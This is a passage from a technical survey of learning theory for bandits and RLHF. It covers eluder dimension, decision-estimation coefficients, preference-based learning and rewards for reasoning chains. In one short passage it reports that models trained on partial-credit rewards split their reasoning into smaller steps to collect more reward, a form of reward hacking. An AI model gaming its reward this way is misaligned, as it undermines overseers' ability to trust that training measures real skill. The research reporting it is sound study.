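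For example, suppose the reward in 20 dimensions is ⟨θ, a⟩ for a unit vector θ, and we want an action within 1/8 of the best. Such an action must have an inner product of at least 7/8 with θ, which is also the condition for hitting one of the narrow peaks of the previous section, so N is about 9.5 million for both problems. But Rajaraman and colleagues give a rate of order d²/Δ for the linear problem, or about 3,200 tries, while finding a peak takes more than 4.7 million.

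The DEC distinguishes these two problems, so Chen and colleagues combine it with N. Let conv F be the set of all averages of functions in F. Under mild conditions, and again ignoring logarithms, the number of rounds is at least

max{ T_DEC(F), log N(2Δ) }

and at most

T_DEC(conv F) · log N(Δ/2).

The new upper bound replaces the log |F| in the earlier one with log N, which can be much smaller. For concave rewards in d dimensions, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class is exponential in d, while log N is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. If F contains all averages of its functions, as it does for linear, concave or Lipschitz rewards, the new upper bound is at most about the square of the lower bound.

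For other classes, averaging can remove the structure that makes learning easy. In the original cheating code, we can average a function whose best ordinary action is i with one whose best ordinary action has the opposite binary digits. Every code action then has reward −1/2, whatever i is. We can choose the ordinary rewards so that the average gives 0.95 to action i and 0.5 to the other ordinary actions, so conv F contains a needle class. With a million ordinary actions, T_DEC(conv F) is of order a million, although a learner can read the 20-digit code in under 1,000 rounds.

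### Why no combinatorial dimension works

The VC dimension is simpler than both the DEC and N. To prove that a class has VC dimension at least 3, we only need to find three inputs on which the class produces all eight patterns of labels. Brukhim and colleagues ask whether any measure that can be checked this way can determine which bandit problems are learnable.

Under a 2019 definition by Ben-David and colleagues, a dimension has finite character if, whenever it is at least k, this can be shown using a finite set of actions and the values that functions in the class take on them. The eluder dimension has finite character because an eluder sequence of length k shows that the dimension is at least k. To characterise learnability, a dimension must be large only when a learner needs many queries and small only when a few are enough.

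Brukhim and colleagues prove that no dimension with finite character can characterize bandit learnability, even for finite classes. Take a class with dimension at least k and a finite set X of actions on which this can be checked. Choose an action x₀ outside X, and change every function at x₀ so that its reward there encodes the function's best action. The values on X are unchanged, so the dimension is still at least k. But a learner can now find the best action with two queries, however large k is. It queries x₀, reads off the encoded action and queries that. If x₀ has the higher reward, x₀ is the best action.

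This proof assumes noiseless rewards. A simpler change, which also works with noise, is to give x₀ a reward of 1 under every function. The learner can then play x₀ without exploring, and the demonstration on X remains valid.

The same argument fails in classification because the learner does not choose its inputs. If all the examples come from a set that is hard to learn, adding easier inputs outside it doesn't help. A bandit learner can choose any action that provides information or reward, so finding a set of difficult actions is not enough to prove that the whole problem is difficult.

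The theorem does not contradict the results on the DEC or the hitting probability, because neither quantity has finite character. Both involve a minimum or maximum over distributions on all the actions. If we add an action with reward 1 under every function, the hitting probability rises to 1 and the DEC falls to 0. To show that either quantity indicates a hard problem, we have to check every action, not just a finite set.

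### Two queries but no efficient algorithm

Even when a few queries are enough, choosing them can be computationally infeasible. Brukhim and colleagues build a class from logical formulas with n true-or-false variables. The reward of one special action encodes a formula. There is also one action for each of the 2^n assignments of values to the variables, and another 2^n actions, one of which may be a prize with reward 1. If the formula is satisfiable, the reward of its first satisfying assignment encodes which action is the prize. All other rewards are 0. The class also includes functions with no prize, for which the special action is best.

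A learner with unlimited computing power can identify the best action in two queries, by querying the special action, computing the satisfying assignment and querying that. An efficient learner would have to find a satisfying assignment, which is an NP-complete problem, or guess the prize among 2^n actions. Brukhim and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn these classes in time polynomial in n unless RP = NP, which would mean efficient randomised algorithms exist for all NP problems.

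Finding a function that fits the data, predicting rewards online and maximising a known function are all easy for this class, taking roughly n² steps. So an efficient prediction method isn't enough to make an algorithm like E2D efficient, because all the difficulty can be in choosing which action to try. A similar result holds with noise of variance 1, where the number of queries needed is of order n², up to logarithmic factors.

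### Learnability that set theory leaves open

Without noise, whether a class is learnable can be impossible to prove or refute from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Hanneke and Yang (2023), in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, construct such a class with the real numbers as actions. It is learnable under some additional axioms and unlearnable under others. They also prove that noiseless learnability is equivalent to achieving sublinear regret, so whether sublinear regret is achievable for this class is undecidable too.

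Hanneke and Yang start from a problem that Ben-David and colleagues had shown to be undecidable. In that problem, a learner sees random samples from an unknown distribution and has to choose, from a given collection of sets, one with nearly the highest probability. Whether this is possible depends on the size of the set of real numbers, which ZFC does not settle. They translate it into a bandit problem where some actions have rewards that reflect the probabilities of the sets, and the others provide the samples. A learner that picks one of these other actions at random can decode its reward into a draw from the unknown distribution.

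The result requires infinitely many actions and exact rewards, so it does not apply to responses of at most 100 tokens, which are finite in number, or to the noisy problems covered by the hitting-probability test. By contrast, the theorem of Brukhim and colleagues requires no unusual axioms and rules out a dimension even for finite classes, which are always learnable, so that only the number of queries matters.

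Hanneke and Yang also show that simple characterisations are possible for narrower families, such as noiseless rewards that are always 0 or 1. The number of queries needed is then of order 1/h, where h is the highest probability of finding a 1 that a single random draw can guarantee under every function. Until the learner finds a 1, it sees only zeros, so its choices cannot depend on which function is true. If n queries find a 1 with probability at least 1/2 under every function, then picking one of those n actions at random finds a 1 with probability at least 1/(2n). So n is at least 1/(2h), and about 0.7/h independent draws from the best fixed distribution are enough to find a 1 with probability 1/2.

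## Logistic rewards and learning from comparisons between texts

Most people find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to give each one a score, so developers usually train reward models on comparisons. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the canonical basis for reward models. Each text a has a score f(a), and people prefer a to b with probability

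P(a beats b) = σ(f(a) − f(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Even if the scores are linear in d features, the sigmoid can make the eluder dimension exponentially large in the range of the scores. A learner can avoid much of this exponential dependence by comparing texts of similar quality.

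### Generalised linear rewards

A generalised linear class passes the linear score ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩ through a known increasing function σ, called the link. When the link is the sigmoid, the class can describe yes-or-no rewards, such as clicks on an advert. It also describes comparisons between a and b, with φ(a) − φ(b) as the features of the pair.

Let L and μ be the largest and smallest slopes of the link over the possible scores. Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension is at most of order

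(L/μ)² · d log(1/ε).

The determinant argument for linear rewards needs only one change. If the weights of f_i differ from the true weights by w_i, the error in the predicted reward is between μ and L times |⟨w_i, φ⟩|. The definition of the eluder dimension therefore implies

Σ_{j<i} ⟨w_i, φ_j⟩² ≤ ε²/μ² and |⟨w_i, φ_i⟩| > ε/L.

The scores can now be much further off on the earlier actions than on the new one. Each new action multiplied the determinant by more than 3/2 for linear rewards, but here the guaranteed factor is only 1 + μ²/(2L²). The sequence can therefore be about (L/μ)² times as long.

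For the sigmoid, this ratio grows very quickly with the largest gap between two scores:

| Gap in scores | Probability that the better text wins | Slope of the sigmoid | (L/μ)² for gaps up to this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 30 million |

If scores lie between −S and S, the gap between two scores can reach 2S, where the slope of the logistic function is about e^(−2S). The last row of the table corresponds to S = 5.

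A comparison between very unequal texts almost always has the same outcome, so it reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap. At a gap of 10, the weaker text wins once in about 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 9, once in about 8,100. A learner needs tens of thousands of comparisons to tell the two gaps apart. Estimating a gap z to within about 1 takes on the order of 1/σ′(z) comparisons, which is 4 for equal texts and about 22,000 at a gap of 10.

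The number of comparisons grows by a factor of 5,500, far less than the 30 million in the table. The growth is smaller because nearly certain outcomes are less noisy, which makes small differences in probability easier to detect. The newer analyses below use log loss, which accounts for this effect, unlike squared error.

### Where the exponential comes from

An example shows that the exponential growth is not just a weakness of the upper bound. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and actions are unit vectors, with one extra constant feature so that the score can include a constant term. For each unit vector u, let

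f_u(a) = σ(S⟨u, a⟩ − S).

The mean reward f_u(a) is 1/2 at a = u and at most e^(−S/2) at any vector at least 60° away from u. If the true mean reward is σ(−S) everywhere and m unit vectors are all at least 60° apart, each f_u is wrong by almost 1/2 on its own vector and by at most e^(−S/2) on each of the others. At ε = 1/4, these vectors form an eluder sequence if m is at most e^S/16. With S = 15, this limit is more than 200,000, and the unit sphere in 100 dimensions has room for over ten million vectors this far apart. The functions f_u are smoothed versions of the narrow ReLU peaks in the previous section.

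In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues prove a lower bound for errors measured by excess log loss, which is the expected log loss of a function minus that of the true one. If the link is the sigmoid and scores lie between −S and S, with S at least 4, some classes with d features have a dimension of at least

((d − 1)/4b) · e^(b/4300), where b is the smaller of ⌊S⌋ and d − 1.

This bound is exponential in S when there are enough features, but the constant 1/4300 is so small that the bound does not exceed d − 1 until S reaches about 53,000. The constant is small because the formula has to hold for every S ≥ 4. The more general theorem behind the formula gives an exponent close to S/40 for large S, and the bound then exceeds d − 1 from about S = 290. A score of −290 means a success probability of about 10^(−126), so the theorem is informative only for unrealistic scores. The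 peaks above give larger numbers at moderate scores. Under log loss, they still form a sequence of about e^(S/2)/2 actions, or 900 at S = 15.

### Counting only functions near the truth

The eluder dimension takes the worst case over all scales ε′ ≥ ε. Bakhtiari and colleagues define a localised eluder dimension that only considers scales between ε and a cap τ, so each function in the sequence must have a total excess loss of at most τ on the earlier actions.

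For the sigmoid, they set τ to order e^(−S) and prove that the localised dimension is at most of order d log(1 + S²/ε), with no exponential factor. The ratio L/μ no longer matters because, for functions this close to the truth, the link has about the same slope at the predicted scores as at the true ones. The long sequence of peaks is excluded because each peak's small errors on earlier actions add up to more than τ.

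The learner does not need to know about any of this. It uses ordinary optimism, with a confidence set based on log loss, and only the analysis separates two kinds of rounds:

1. In some rounds, a plausible function still has an excess loss above τ on the action taken. A counting lemma like the earlier one limits the number of these rounds to order β/τ times the localised dimension, where β is the width of the confidence set. Since τ is of order e^(−S), their number is exponential in S, but it grows only logarithmically with T.
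2. In all other rounds, the plausible functions are close enough to the truth for the small dimension to apply.

The result is for costs between 0 and 1, which the learner tries to minimise. If the best action has mean cost c⋆, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

d√(c⋆T) + d²e^S,

ignoring logarithms and powers of S. If the best action costs 0.01 on average, the first term is a tenth of d√T. An analysis based on the original eluder dimension would multiply this term by a factor exponential in S, which could cancel the benefit of a low cost.

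With 100 features, the term d²e^S is still about 1.5 million at S = 5 and 220 million at S = 10, and the bound is vacuous until T exceeds it. Some of this delay is unavoidable. In the example with S = 15 and 100 dimensions, suppose the true function is f_u for a random direction u. Averaged over u, every action succeeds with probability about one in a million. A learner will typically need hundreds of thousands of tries to get its first success, although the best action succeeds half the time.

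This bound comes from a corrected version with a revised definition. According to *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, the version published in 2025 had an extra regret term that grew linearly with T for generalised linear rewards, which made its bound vacuous.

### Choosing both texts

The learner chooses both texts in a comparison, so it can avoid the flat parts of the sigmoid. Two near-optimal texts have a reward gap close to 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, so the learner's comparisons become more informative as it finds better texts.

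Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, who wrote *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, base their algorithm GINOP on this observation. The regret in a round is the best score minus the average score of the two chosen texts. GINOP chooses the pair (a, b) that maximises

f̂(a) + f̂(b) + ω(a, b),

where f̂ is the estimated score function and ω(a, b) is the largest disagreement between plausible functions about the gap between a and b. Since ω(a, a) = 0, the learner gets no bonus for comparing a text with itself.

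Their version of the eluder dimension takes the slope at the true gap into account. A pair counts as new if some function has a total excess log loss of at most ε² on the earlier pairs, but on the new pair

σ′(g⋆) · (g − g⋆)² > ε²,

where g⋆ is the true gap and g is the gap that the function predicts. Errors about very unequal pairs therefore count for little. For linear scores, the dimension is at most of order d log(1 + 1/ε), however large S is. For kernel classes, it is at most of the order of the information gain.

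The regret for linear scores is then at most of order

d√T + κd³,

where κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope, or about e^(2S). In the proof, the uncertainty about each pair first appears multiplied by the square root of the slope at that pair. Replacing this slope with the slope at gap 0 introduces an error that depends on the regret R itself. This leads to an inequality of the form R ≤ A + B√R, so R is at most of order A + B². Only B² contains κ.

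Several earlier algorithms had bounds of order κd√T. The new term d√T matches a known lower bound and has the same order as the regret from observing scores directly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons are statistically as efficient as direct rewards, but this conclusion holds only for very large T. With 10 features and S = 5, the κd³ term is about 22 million, and d√T does not exceed it until about five trillion comparisons. The algorithm may do much better in practice than the bound suggests. In simulations with 10 features, 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier algorithms for linear scores.

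### Raising the standard of comparison

Comparing a language model's responses with increasingly good alternatives can keep the comparisons informative. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some training methods compare each response from the current model with one from the initial model. Suppose the best response scores 10 points more than the initial model's, and the current model's response scores 5 points more. Against the initial model's response, the best response wins 99.995% of the time and the current model's wins 99.3%, so the comparisons barely distinguish them. Against a response as good as the current model's, the best response would win 99.3% of the time and the current model's would win 50%.

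SE-POPO trains the model in stages. It keeps the opponent fixed during each stage, then uses the resulting model as the next opponent. As long as the opponent is far from the best, each stage raises its score by at least a constant amount, so about R stages are enough if the scores span a range R.

Within a stage, the algorithm controls the preference regret, which measures how much less often the current model beats the opponent than the best model would. This regret is at most of order √(dT log |F|) regardless of R, because a large gap in scores adds to it only to the extent that the gap changes the probability of winning. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also measures performance by preference regret. A small preference regret is a weak target on its own, since a model can beat a poor opponent 99.9% of the time and still score far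 below the best model. SE-POPO needs the stronger opponents so that a small preference regret implies a small loss in score. If a response scores at most 1 point more than the opponent's, its shortfall in score is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability.

SE-POPO needs on the order of dR⁷ log |F| / Δ² comparisons in total to come within Δ of the best score. This is the first bound for this setting that is polynomial in R. But R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R exceeds about 21, so the improvement applies only to very large ranges, which can arise when one response is correct and the others are not.

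Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. After three rounds, a model trained on comparisons between its own responses beat the base model 91.2% of the time. A model trained on comparisons between its responses and the initial model's won 89.4% of the time, and this second model's distribution of rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds. The gain from SE-POPO itself was small. On held-out prompts, a simplified version won 73.3% of the time, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two existing methods.

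### Preferences without scores

People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible under the Bradley–Terry model because it derives preferences from scores. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, instead consider a class 𝒫 of functions that directly give the probability that one response beats another. Their eluder dimension for 𝒫 is nearly the squared eluder coefficient, applied to a prompt with two responses instead of a single action, and each round adds at most 1 to the sum.

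As in the tilted sampling problem, the objective includes a KL penalty of weight 1/η for moving away from the base model. Without scores, the target is a Nash equilibrium, a model against which no other model has an advantage once the penalties are included. The learner in each round draws one response from its estimate of the target and one from the base model, observes which wins, and refits 𝒫 by maximum likelihood. It uses no optimism. The regret is at most of order

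e^η · d_𝒫 · log(|𝒫|T/δ),

where d_𝒫 is the eluder dimension of 𝒫.

This greedy rule works because each response's probability under any possible target is between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the base model. Sampling from the base model therefore already explores every response that the target might produce, though possibly e^η times less often. Optimistic methods can avoid the factor e^η, but they need confidence sets.

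Wu and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for Bradley–Terry scores between 0 and 1. On that range, the slope of the sigmoid is never less than about 0.197, so flat slopes are not a problem. If the scores had a range R, the smallest slope would shrink like e^(−R), and the factor e^η would become e^(ηR).

### Bilinear preferences

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, calculate the eluder dimension for a class that allows cycles. The probability that a beats b is

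σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ and rank at most 2r. This condition ensures that swapping a and b reverses the sign of the score. For example, let d = 2, let Θ have 2 in its upper right corner and −2 in its lower left, and place the features of three texts 120° apart on the unit circle. Each text then beats the next one around the circle 85% of the time. If one feature is constant, the class also includes the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores.

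The expression φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b) is linear in the d² products of a feature of a and a feature of b, so the bound for generalised linear classes gives an eluder dimension of order d²(L/μ)² log(1/ε). For the link σ(z) = 1/2 + z, Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d² log(1/ε), even if Θ has rank 2. A rank-2 matrix can involve just two features, and comparisons that test one pair of features may reveal nothing about the others. With 4,000 features, there are about 8 million such pairs, although about 8,000 numbers can describe any rank-2 matrix. Low rank therefore reduces the estimation term, which is only of order dr, but does not improve the order of the eluder dimension.

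Inserting both quantities into the bound for greedy sampling gives a regret of order

e^η · d³r · (L/μ)² · (log T)².

With d = 100, r = 1, η = 1 and scores up to 5, this bound is about 4 billion before including the logarithms. It also cannot give a useful bound on ordinary regret, which has no KL penalty. To make the penalty negligible, η would have to increase with T, and Lee and colleagues show that no choice of η reduces this bound to order T^(1−γ) for any γ > 0.

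Their main result avoids the eluder dimension and the factor e^η by assuming the learner has a sampling distribution covering all d feature directions. If the average squared feature in every direction is at least C, the regret is of order ηd⁴(log T)²/(μC). Since C is at most 1/d, this bound is at least of order ηd⁵/μ. For the values above, it improves on the eluder-based bound only if η exceeds about 9.

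### Derived and assumed dimensions

Li and colleagues derive a bound on the eluder dimension for generalised linear classes, and Bakhtiari and colleagues derive a smaller bound for the localised version. Ben Yahmed and colleagues derive bounds for linear and kernel scores, and Lee and colleagues for bilinear preferences. Wu and colleagues leave the dimension unspecified in their regret bound. Chen and colleagues assume that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and both responses. This assumption makes the dimension small, but linear scores passed through a sigmoid do not generally satisfy it with the same features.

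All the derivations start from a fixed feature map or kernel, so they do not cover a neural reward model that learns its features along with the scores. Collecting comparisons instead of scores does not remove this limitation. For example, the narrow ReLU peaks all give reward 0 to the action at the centre of the ball, so comparing other actions with that one produces an eluder sequence as long as the one for scores.

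## Reasoning chains with one correct answer

Suppose a language model must solve a mathematics problem in L steps, choosing each step from S options. It receives a reward of 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The problem's difficulty depends on what the learner finds out from a failed attempt. This looks like the worst kind of reward for exploration, because a solution with one mistake scores no better than random text.

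### Ten steps with ten options each

Each action is a whole chain of steps, so there are S^L actions. If any chain could be the correct one, this is the needle class with rewards of 0 and 1 instead of 1/2 and 1.

With S = 10 and L = 10, there are 10^10 chains. The class is easy to estimate, since log |F| = L log S is only 23. But its eluder dimension is 10^10 − 1, and its DEC is close to 1 for any γ far below 10^10. A learner that tries the chains in any order fails about 5 billion times on average before it finds the correct one. At 1,000 attempts per second, the search takes 58 days on average, or 1.6 billion years if L = 20.

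### When real tasks fit this model

A combination lock fits the model exactly. A mathematics or coding task fits only if the grader checks every step, accepts a single chain and reveals nothing about a failed attempt except that it failed. The learner must also have no reason to prefer some steps to others, but a base model may already assign high probability to the correct steps.

Graders usually check less than they do in the model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the common reward in mathematics and coding depends only on the final answer, so a chain with wrong steps can still earn it. On the AIME, a US school mathematics contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A learner that guesses without reasoning, and never repeats a guess, needs about 500 attempts on average, however many steps a proper solution takes. This makes the reward easy to find, but the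 learner may find it without learning to solve the problem.

Having more than one valid solution helps only if there are very many. If 1,000 of the 10^10 chains are correct, a random attempt succeeds only once in 10 million. The number of valid chains grows much faster if each step has several acceptable options. If two of the ten options are acceptable at every step, about one chain in 10 million (5^10) is correct. If five are acceptable, one chain in 1,024 is correct.

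Known structure reduces the number of candidates in a similar way. If the learner can tell from the previous step that only three of the ten options make sense at each step, 3^10 = 59,049 chains remain. If the method chosen in the first step determines every later step, only ten chains remain.

Partial credit changes the problem most. Suppose a test checks the first five steps separately from the last five, as unit tests can do for parts of a program. The learner then has two searches of 100,000 candidates each, instead of one search of 10 billion. If the test checks each pair of steps separately, the learner has five searches of 100 candidates each.

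If the reward is the fraction of correct steps, it is linear in 100 features, one for each option at each position. Without noise, the learner can change one step at a time and see whether the score rises, which takes at most 91 attempts. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, detecting a change of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 attempts, so the total is roughly 10,000.

### Testing hypotheses on feedback

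A grader can also help without giving partial credit, by describing what went wrong. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) extend the eluder dimension to this case in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. Their learner takes an action and receives text feedback on it, but never sees the reward that determines its regret.

A hypothesis η is a description of the problem that determines both the reward r_η(a) of every action and the feedback that the learner would receive on it. One hypothesis, η⋆, is true. Xu and colleagues make three assumptions:

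1. The learner knows the reward mapping, so it can work out the reward of any action under any given hypothesis.
2. The learner has a verifier, a function ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1 that measures how badly hypothesis η fits feedback o on action a. The loss is 0 if they are consistent.
3. The feedback is unbiased, meaning that no hypothesis has a lower expected loss than the true one on any action.

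The learner doesn't need a model of how the feedback arises. In practice, a language model can act as the verifier and assign the rewards. If its rewards are wrong by up to δ, the regret bound increases by order δT.

The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence a_1, …, a_m such that, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each a_i comes with a hypothesis η_i satisfying

|r_{η_i}(a_i) − r_{η⋆}(a_i)| > ε′ and Σ_{j<i} excess(η_i, a_j) ≤ ε′²,

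for the worst choice of η⋆. Here excess(η, a) is the expected loss of η on the feedback for action a, minus that of η⋆. In other words, the learner tests hypotheses on the feedback for earlier actions, but what matters on the new action is how wrong they are about its reward. If the feedback is the reward itself and the loss is the squared error, this is the ordinary eluder dimension.

### Four kinds of feedback on the same chains

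Xu and colleagues apply their measure to reasoning chains with four kinds of feedback. The table gives the order they report for the dimension. It also gives the exact value for S = L = 10, assuming the verifier returns 0 when a hypothesis predicts the feedback exactly and 1 otherwise.

| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | S = L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | S^L | 9,999,999,999 |
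| Position of the first wrong step | S·L | 90 |
| Position and correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| The full correct chain | constant | 1 |

The first row is the needle class, where each failed attempt rules out only one chain, so the dimension is S^L − 1.

For the second row, consider a chain a_i in the sequence whose first wrong step is at position l.

1. The true reward of a_i is 0, so η_i can be wrong about it only by giving it reward 1. This means that η_i is the hypothesis that a_i is the correct chain.
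2. Suppose an earlier chain a_j also went wrong first at position l. Under η_i, the first error in a_j is the first step where it differs from a_i. To match the feedback, this must be step l, so the two chains use different options there.
3. There are only S − 1 wrong options at position l, so at most S − 1 chains in the sequence can go wrong first at that position. Over all positions, this allows at most (S − 1)·L chains.
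4. The correct chain cannot make the sequence longer. It can only come last, because the feedback on it settles the question. It can also appear only while some wrong hypothesis remains, so it takes the place of at least one wrong chain.

A sequence that goes through the nine wrong options for the first step, then the nine for the second, and so on reaches the limit of 90. For a verifier with a graded loss, Xu and colleagues give a bound of S·L + 1 when ε is below 1/(2L). A learner that searches in the same order and keeps each correct step it finds fails 45 times on average, compared with 5 billion times for a learner that sees only the reward.

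The small values in the second and third rows depend on comparing every hypothesis with the truth. Xu and colleagues' definition allows any pair of hypotheses, and the pair can change from one action to the next. Under that definition, the dimension for first-error feedback is at least nine billion, because two hypotheses that differ only in the last step predict the same feedback on every chain that goes wrong earlier. The sequence can therefore include nine chains for each of the 10^9 ways to choose the first nine steps. However, the proofs for these rows in effect keep the true hypothesis fixed, and the regret bound below needs only the version that compares hypotheses with the truth.

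If the feedback marks every step as right or wrong, the dimension is S − 1, regardless of the chain's length. A position that is wrong in the last chain of the sequence must have been wrong in all earlier chains, with a different option each time. With two options per step (S = 2), the dimension is 1, which is the value Xu and colleagues derive for strings of bits.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if the verifier distinguishes hypotheses at least as well as their rewards do, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension once the loss is rescaled. All four kinds of feedback in the table meet this condition.

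### HELiX

HELiX, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps all hypotheses whose average loss is close to the lowest. If some action is optimal under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it chooses an action optimistically. Its regret is at most of order

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √D,

up to logarithms, where N is the number of hypotheses and D is the transfer eluder dimension. The exponent is 3/4 instead of 1/2 because the analysis assumes only that the loss is between 0 and 1. Noise can then make a wrong hypothesis look better than the truth by a total loss of order √T, so the confidence set must be wide. For certain squared losses, the regret improves to order √(D · T · log N).

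With first-error feedback and S = L = 10, D = 90 and log N = 23. Ignoring constants, the general bound becomes informative after about 190,000 rounds, and a bound of the squared-loss form would become informative after about 2,000. Both are far weaker than the guarantee for step-by-step search, which never fails more than 90 times. The bounds also hold under noisy feedback, while the search relies on every report being correct.

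The transfer eluder dimension can also greatly overstate the difficulty. Xu and colleagues give an example where the feedback always identifies the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others. The dimension can then be infinite, even though one round is enough to learn which action is best. HELiX handles this case because it stops exploring once all remaining hypotheses share a best action.

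The experimenters tested a simplified version on two games, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. In each turn, the model proposed three hypotheses and an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. On each of 20 Battleship maps, it had 20 turns to sink three hidden ships. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares. The experimenters measured cumulative reward, which the model never saw. In Battleship, for example, a hit that didn't sink the ship earned 0.5 points. In Minesweeper, a safe square earned 0.2 points, solving the game earned 1 and an invalid move lost 0.2.

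HELiX collected more reward in both games than a baseline that proposes one hypothesis and one action per turn, but it used 4.0 times as many tokens in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper. A version of HELiX that never checks for agreement used even more tokens, about 4.5 times the baseline in both games, and scored lower than the full version. Extra computation therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but Xu and colleagues did not compare HELiX with a baseline that had the same token budget.

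In ten Battleship games checked by hand, the proposed hypotheses included the true one in about 96% of turns. This supports the assumptions, but the regret bound does not cover the tested version, because three sampled hypotheses are not a full confidence set.

### First errors in real solutions

First-error feedback is also available for real mathematics problems, though it is less reliable than in the theoretical model. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to find the first wrong step in each failed solution. Of 3,000 failed solutions from training, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. A reward based only on the final answer gives all of these solutions the same score.

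Liu and colleagues also let a model continue from the correct part of its failed solutions. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, all 32 original attempts had failed, but at least one continuation succeeded. The extra attempts may explain part of this, since the model wrote 32 continuations for each correct beginning.

Their training method gives a failed solution half the usual reward for the steps before its first error. For a simple tree of reasoning steps with two options at each of L levels, they prove that learning takes on the order of L attempts with this reward, but at least on the order of 2^L/L if only the final answer is rewarded. The gains in practice were much smaller. Across eight benchmarks, the average score of three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters rose by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points over standard training on final answers. These models already solved between 17%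 and 37% of the problems before training, so correct answers were not rare.

Rewarding correct steps also lets models gain reward by changing how they divide their reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that models split their reasoning into more and smaller steps, because this moved text from the wrong step into the rewarded part. The researchers reduced the effect by not rewarding the end of the correct part.

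Rewarding the reasoning steps can matter even when they carry little weight. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, a controlled study from 2026, found that training on final answers alone made models worse than before at abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given observations. Giving 20% of the reward weight to matching the correct reasoning removed this decline.

### Reward at the end or at each step

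Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. Seeing only this total is usually not much worse than seeing every step's reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, seeing only the total increases the difficulty by at most a polynomial in the number of steps.

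*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies learning from a fixed dataset that records only the total reward of each L-step chain. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, coming within ε of the best total takes on the order of L⁴/ε² examples. When the learner sees every step's reward, the lower bound is of order L³/ε².

When a reward requires all L steps to be right, any learner may provably need on the order of 2^L examples. This holds even if the dataset contains each step of the best solution at least half as often as the best solution would. With two options per step, random chains meet this condition, but only one in 2^L is entirely correct, so good coverage of each step does not ensure good coverage of whole solutions. With 20 steps, bringing the expected loss below 1/8 takes more than 260,000 examples.

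*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own data and sees only the sum of the rewards. The learner needs on the order of C·d·L³/ε² attempts, where d measures the size of the function classes and C is the coverability. This is again within a factor of about L of what is known for step-by-step rewards. C is small if, for each step, one fixed distribution gives reasonable probability to every situation and choice that some strategy would often reach. For texts, however, the situation at each step is everything written so far, so if the learner considers all possible chains, C is S^L, which makes the guarantee useless.

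The learner can also go wrong in dividing a total among the steps. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for option A or 0.19 for option B. A learner might instead estimate that the first step earns nothing and that A and B earn 0.38 and 0.39. This estimate gives the correct total for B, 0.39, so the learner keeps choosing B and never discovers that A would give 0.40. Their algorithm avoids this error by estimating the step rewards and future rewards jointly and optimistically.

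Without a small C, seeing only the sum can be exponentially worse. Chen and colleagues prove this with a two-step problem in which the learner chooses a unit vector a from a finite set, and an unknown vector v from the same set determines the rewards:

- Step 1: (1/3) [1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + relu(⟨a, v⟩ − b)]
- Step 2: (1/3) [1 − ⟨a, v⟩]

The linear terms cancel in the sum, which leaves 2/3 + (1/3) relu(⟨a, v⟩ − b). This is one of the narrow peaks from the section on ReLU neurons, so a learner that sees only the total reward needs exponentially many attempts in the dimension d of the vectors. But the reward for step 2 is linear, so a learner that sees the reward for each step needs only on the order of d²/ε² attempts.

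Each action has the same total reward in both versions of this problem, so any measure that depends only on total rewards has the same value for both. The amount of exploration needed depends on the feedback as well as the function class, so the same texts can be easy to search with one kind of grader feedback and hard with another.

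## Rewards computed from a language model's features

Developers usually build a reward model by adding one linear layer to a language model. If the rest of the network stays fixed, every reward the model can produce is linear in the same few thousand features. The eluder dimension and the DEC then depend on the number of features, not on the number of possible texts. This is the strongest reason to expect both measures to be small for text. But the argument applies to human judgement only if that judgement is close to linear in those features, and even a small departure from linearity can add a lot of regret.

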